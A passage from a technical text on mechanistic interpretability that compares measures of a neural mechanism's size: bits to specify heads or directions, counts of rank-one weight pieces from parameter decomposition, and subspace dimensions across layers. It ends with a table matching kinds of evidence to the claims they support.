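| 26 of 144 attention heads | 0 | 95 |
| 18 of 131,072 neurons | 0 | 253 |
| 1 direction in 768 dimensions | 767 | 6,136 |
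| A 256-dimensional subspace of 768 dimensions | 131,072 | 1,048,576 |

By this measure, one arbitrary direction in GPT-2 Small takes about 65 times as many bits to specify as the list of 26 heads for indirect objects. A 256-dimensional subspace, the largest that Geiger and colleagues used for one variable in BERT, takes over a million bits. The phrase "one direction" leaves out which direction is meant, so it can sound simpler than "26 heads".

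Eight bits per number is generous. If the entries of a typical direction lie between −0.15 and 0.15, rounding them to 8 bits turns the direction by about half a degree, and rounding to 4 bits turns it by about 9 degrees. Four bits might be enough for many purposes, but using them would only halve the total number of bits.

Oddly, the description length given by the formula rises until k is half of d and then falls, reaching zero when k = d, because "the whole state" needs no further description. When d = 768, a 767-dimensional subspace has exactly the same description length as a single direction. Description length and dimension are therefore different measures, even when applied only to subspaces.

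A direction derived from the weights takes far fewer bits to specify than an arbitrary one. Naming two of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens specifies the difference between two rows of its output matrix, and takes about 31 bits. The direction that Makelov and colleagues calculated from the name-copying heads also has a short description, because naming three of 144 heads takes about 19 bits and the rest is a short formula. This direction is similar to the one that DAS found, so its short description captures much of the DAS direction's longer one. The calculated direction also has no free parameters to fit to the training pairs.

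A trained direction also has a short description, consisting of the training code, the data and the random seed. But that description has to include the data, and the same procedure would produce some direction even if the network contained no mechanism. Two bit counts are comparable only if the same kinds of description are allowed for both.

Both kinds of description locate a mechanism without specifying what its parts compute, so a mechanism that takes few bits to locate can still be complicated. The 95 bits identify the 26 heads, but those heads contain about 5.1 million weights (four 768 × 64 matrices per head). Likewise, the 6,136 bits locate a signal but don't describe how any component produces it or responds to it.

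### Counting simple pieces of the weights

Parameter decomposition tries to measure the computation itself. It divides a network's weights into pieces and counts how many of them the network needs for an input. Braun and colleagues based their version on the principle that the shortest accurate description is the best, and trained the pieces to meet three conditions:

- Together, they add up to the original weights.
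- The network needs as few of them as possible for any one input.
- Each piece is as simple as possible.

The method measures simplicity mainly by rank, the number of independent directions a matrix can write to. Rank is also a dimension, but of an operation instead of a state. A rank-one piece reads the state along one direction and writes the result along another, so it includes the reading and writing that a subspace of activations leaves out. A piece can also involve many neurons, or even several layers. In three toy networks, the method recovered the known mechanisms with small errors, including some mechanisms that spanned two or more layers.

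*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) made the approach more practical. It uses rank-one pieces and learns to predict how important each one is for a given input, whereas the earlier method kept a fixed number of pieces per batch (*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, 2025).

Bushnaq and colleagues extended the approach to a complete four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They divided its 24 weight matrices (all except those that convert tokens to and from vectors) into 38,912 rank-one pieces, of which 9,972 ended up in use. On average, the model needed 205 pieces at each token position: 45 in the first layer, 19 in the second, 50 in the third and 92 in the last. These counts measure the size of the computation, not of the signals between layers.

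The count depends heavily on how we define a necessary piece. If two pieces have opposite effects that cancel, removing both leaves the output unchanged, so a test that removes all supposedly unnecessary pieces together would count neither. But removing only one would change the output. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore also remove pieces partially and in different combinations, including combinations an optimizer chooses to do as much damage as possible.

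The difference is large for the prompt "The princess lost", after which the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The table shows the two sets of pieces found for this prediction.

| Test used to choose the pieces | Pieces kept | Probability of "her" with only these pieces | Probability after the most damaging removals they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove all the others together | 6 | 0.895 | Below 0.0005 |
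| Also remove the others in random and damaging combinations | 150 | 1.000 | 0.443 |

Six pieces are enough to produce the right word, "her", and they form two short paths that are easy to interpret. One carries gender information from "princess", and the other responds to the verb "lost". But the six pieces give "her" a higher probability than the full model does, because they leave out much of what supports other words. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the small set is sufficient for the answer but doesn't fully account for the computation. They believe the same problem affects much of the work that finds circuits by removing everything else, which would make many published component counts too low.

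The example also shows how much a mechanism's dimension can differ from the amount of computation behind it. The choice between "her" and "his" is one-dimensional at the final state, and specifying an arbitrary direction in this model's stream takes 767 numbers. The 150 pieces contain up to 576,000 numbers, about 2% of the model's 28 million weights outside the token matrices. The comparison isn't exact, because the pieces had to make "her" likely among all tokens. Making it only more likely than "his" might take fewer pieces.

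Similar behaviors share some of the 150 pieces. For "The prince lost", the same procedure kept 160 pieces, 95 of which also appear at the same token position in the "princess" set. As with neurons for arithmetic, adding the two counts would overstate the total.

These counts come with a loss of accuracy. When Bushnaq and colleagues ran the model with only the pieces marked as important for each input, its loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, which the original model reached after about 12% of its training compute. The pieces also failed when an optimizer searched longer for damaging removals. After 20 steps, the removals changed the output distribution moderately (a divergence of 0.83), but after 320 steps the divergence was 40.2. Complete resistance to such removals may not be desirable, since an optimizer can combine many tiny, normally irrelevant effects into a large one. But nobody knows how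 much resistance a count should require, so researchers have to choose a threshold, much as they do for IIA in a sweep over k.

Rank is also an imperfect measure of simplicity. Two unrelated operations can sometimes fit into a single rank-one piece if the network never uses them on the same input. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this and added a penalty on pieces important for many inputs, which encourages such pieces to split. They write that the field still lacks a general, principled measure of how simple a piece is. Their count also omits how the pieces interact at the neurons' nonlinearities, where the parity network performs its computation.

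Even so, this comes closer to measuring the size of a mechanism than a subspace dimension or a list of heads does. Its main limitation is scale. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a model with 67 million parameters, and earlier work on the larger GPT-2 Small covered only one layer. By contrast, researchers have measured subspace dimensions in models with billions of parameters.

### Measuring the dimension at every layer

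Measuring the dimension at several layers is a less compute-intensive way to include more of the computation. In BERT, with 64 dimensions for each variable, the causal model with both negation and lexical entailment had an IIA of 0.65 at layer 7, 0.96 at layer 9 and 0.91 at layer 11. Measuring only layer 9 would not show that the two variables become available at that token only after layer 7.

A profile like this is complete only if each measurement covers every token position through which the variable could pass. Tanyel and Ayvaz call a site that does this a complete cut. All the token positions in a layer together form a complete cut, but a single position usually doesn't. In their movie review example, patching only the adjective or only the verb at layer 2 has about half the effect of patching every position. A single direction at one of these words would therefore miss about half of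 what the layer passes on.

Adding up the dimensions over all layers would not give a meaningful size. The residual stream keeps a value until a component changes it, so a one-dimensional signal that stays unchanged for ten layers would add 10 to the total, even though no computation took place. The parity network would add almost nothing, because the signals before and after its 20 neurons are both one-dimensional.

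A profile is more useful for dividing a computation into stages. Experimenters can look for layers where a variable passes through a narrow subspace, then count the heads, neurons or weight pieces between one such layer and the next. The dimensions describe each stage's input and output, and the counts describe the size of the stage itself. The whole mechanism is compact only if the dimensions and the counts are both small.

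### Matching the claim to the evidence

In the table, a subspace is validated if its dimension comes from a sweep on new pairs, it outperforms random subspaces, and it passes the checks for unused pathways and excess.

| Evidence | Strongest claim about size |
|---|---|
| A probe reads the variable from k directions | The information is available in k directions, whether or not the network uses them |
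| A trained k-dimensional subspace changes the output, without further checks | None |
| m − 1 directions control a choice between m answers at the final state | None, since the output matrix guarantees it |
| A validated k-dimensional subspace at one earlier site | The network passes this variable through k dimensions at that site |
| Validated subspaces at complete cuts in several layers | The variable passes through narrow subspaces at those layers |
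| A small set of components with faithfulness close to 1 | These components are enough for the behavior when the others stay at their averages |
| Narrow subspaces at complete cuts, and few heads and neurons between them | The mechanism is compact in terms of the network's architecture, for the inputs tested |
| Few simple weight pieces, which still give the behavior under damaging removals of the others | The computation is compact, by that method's measure of simplicity and for the inputs tested |
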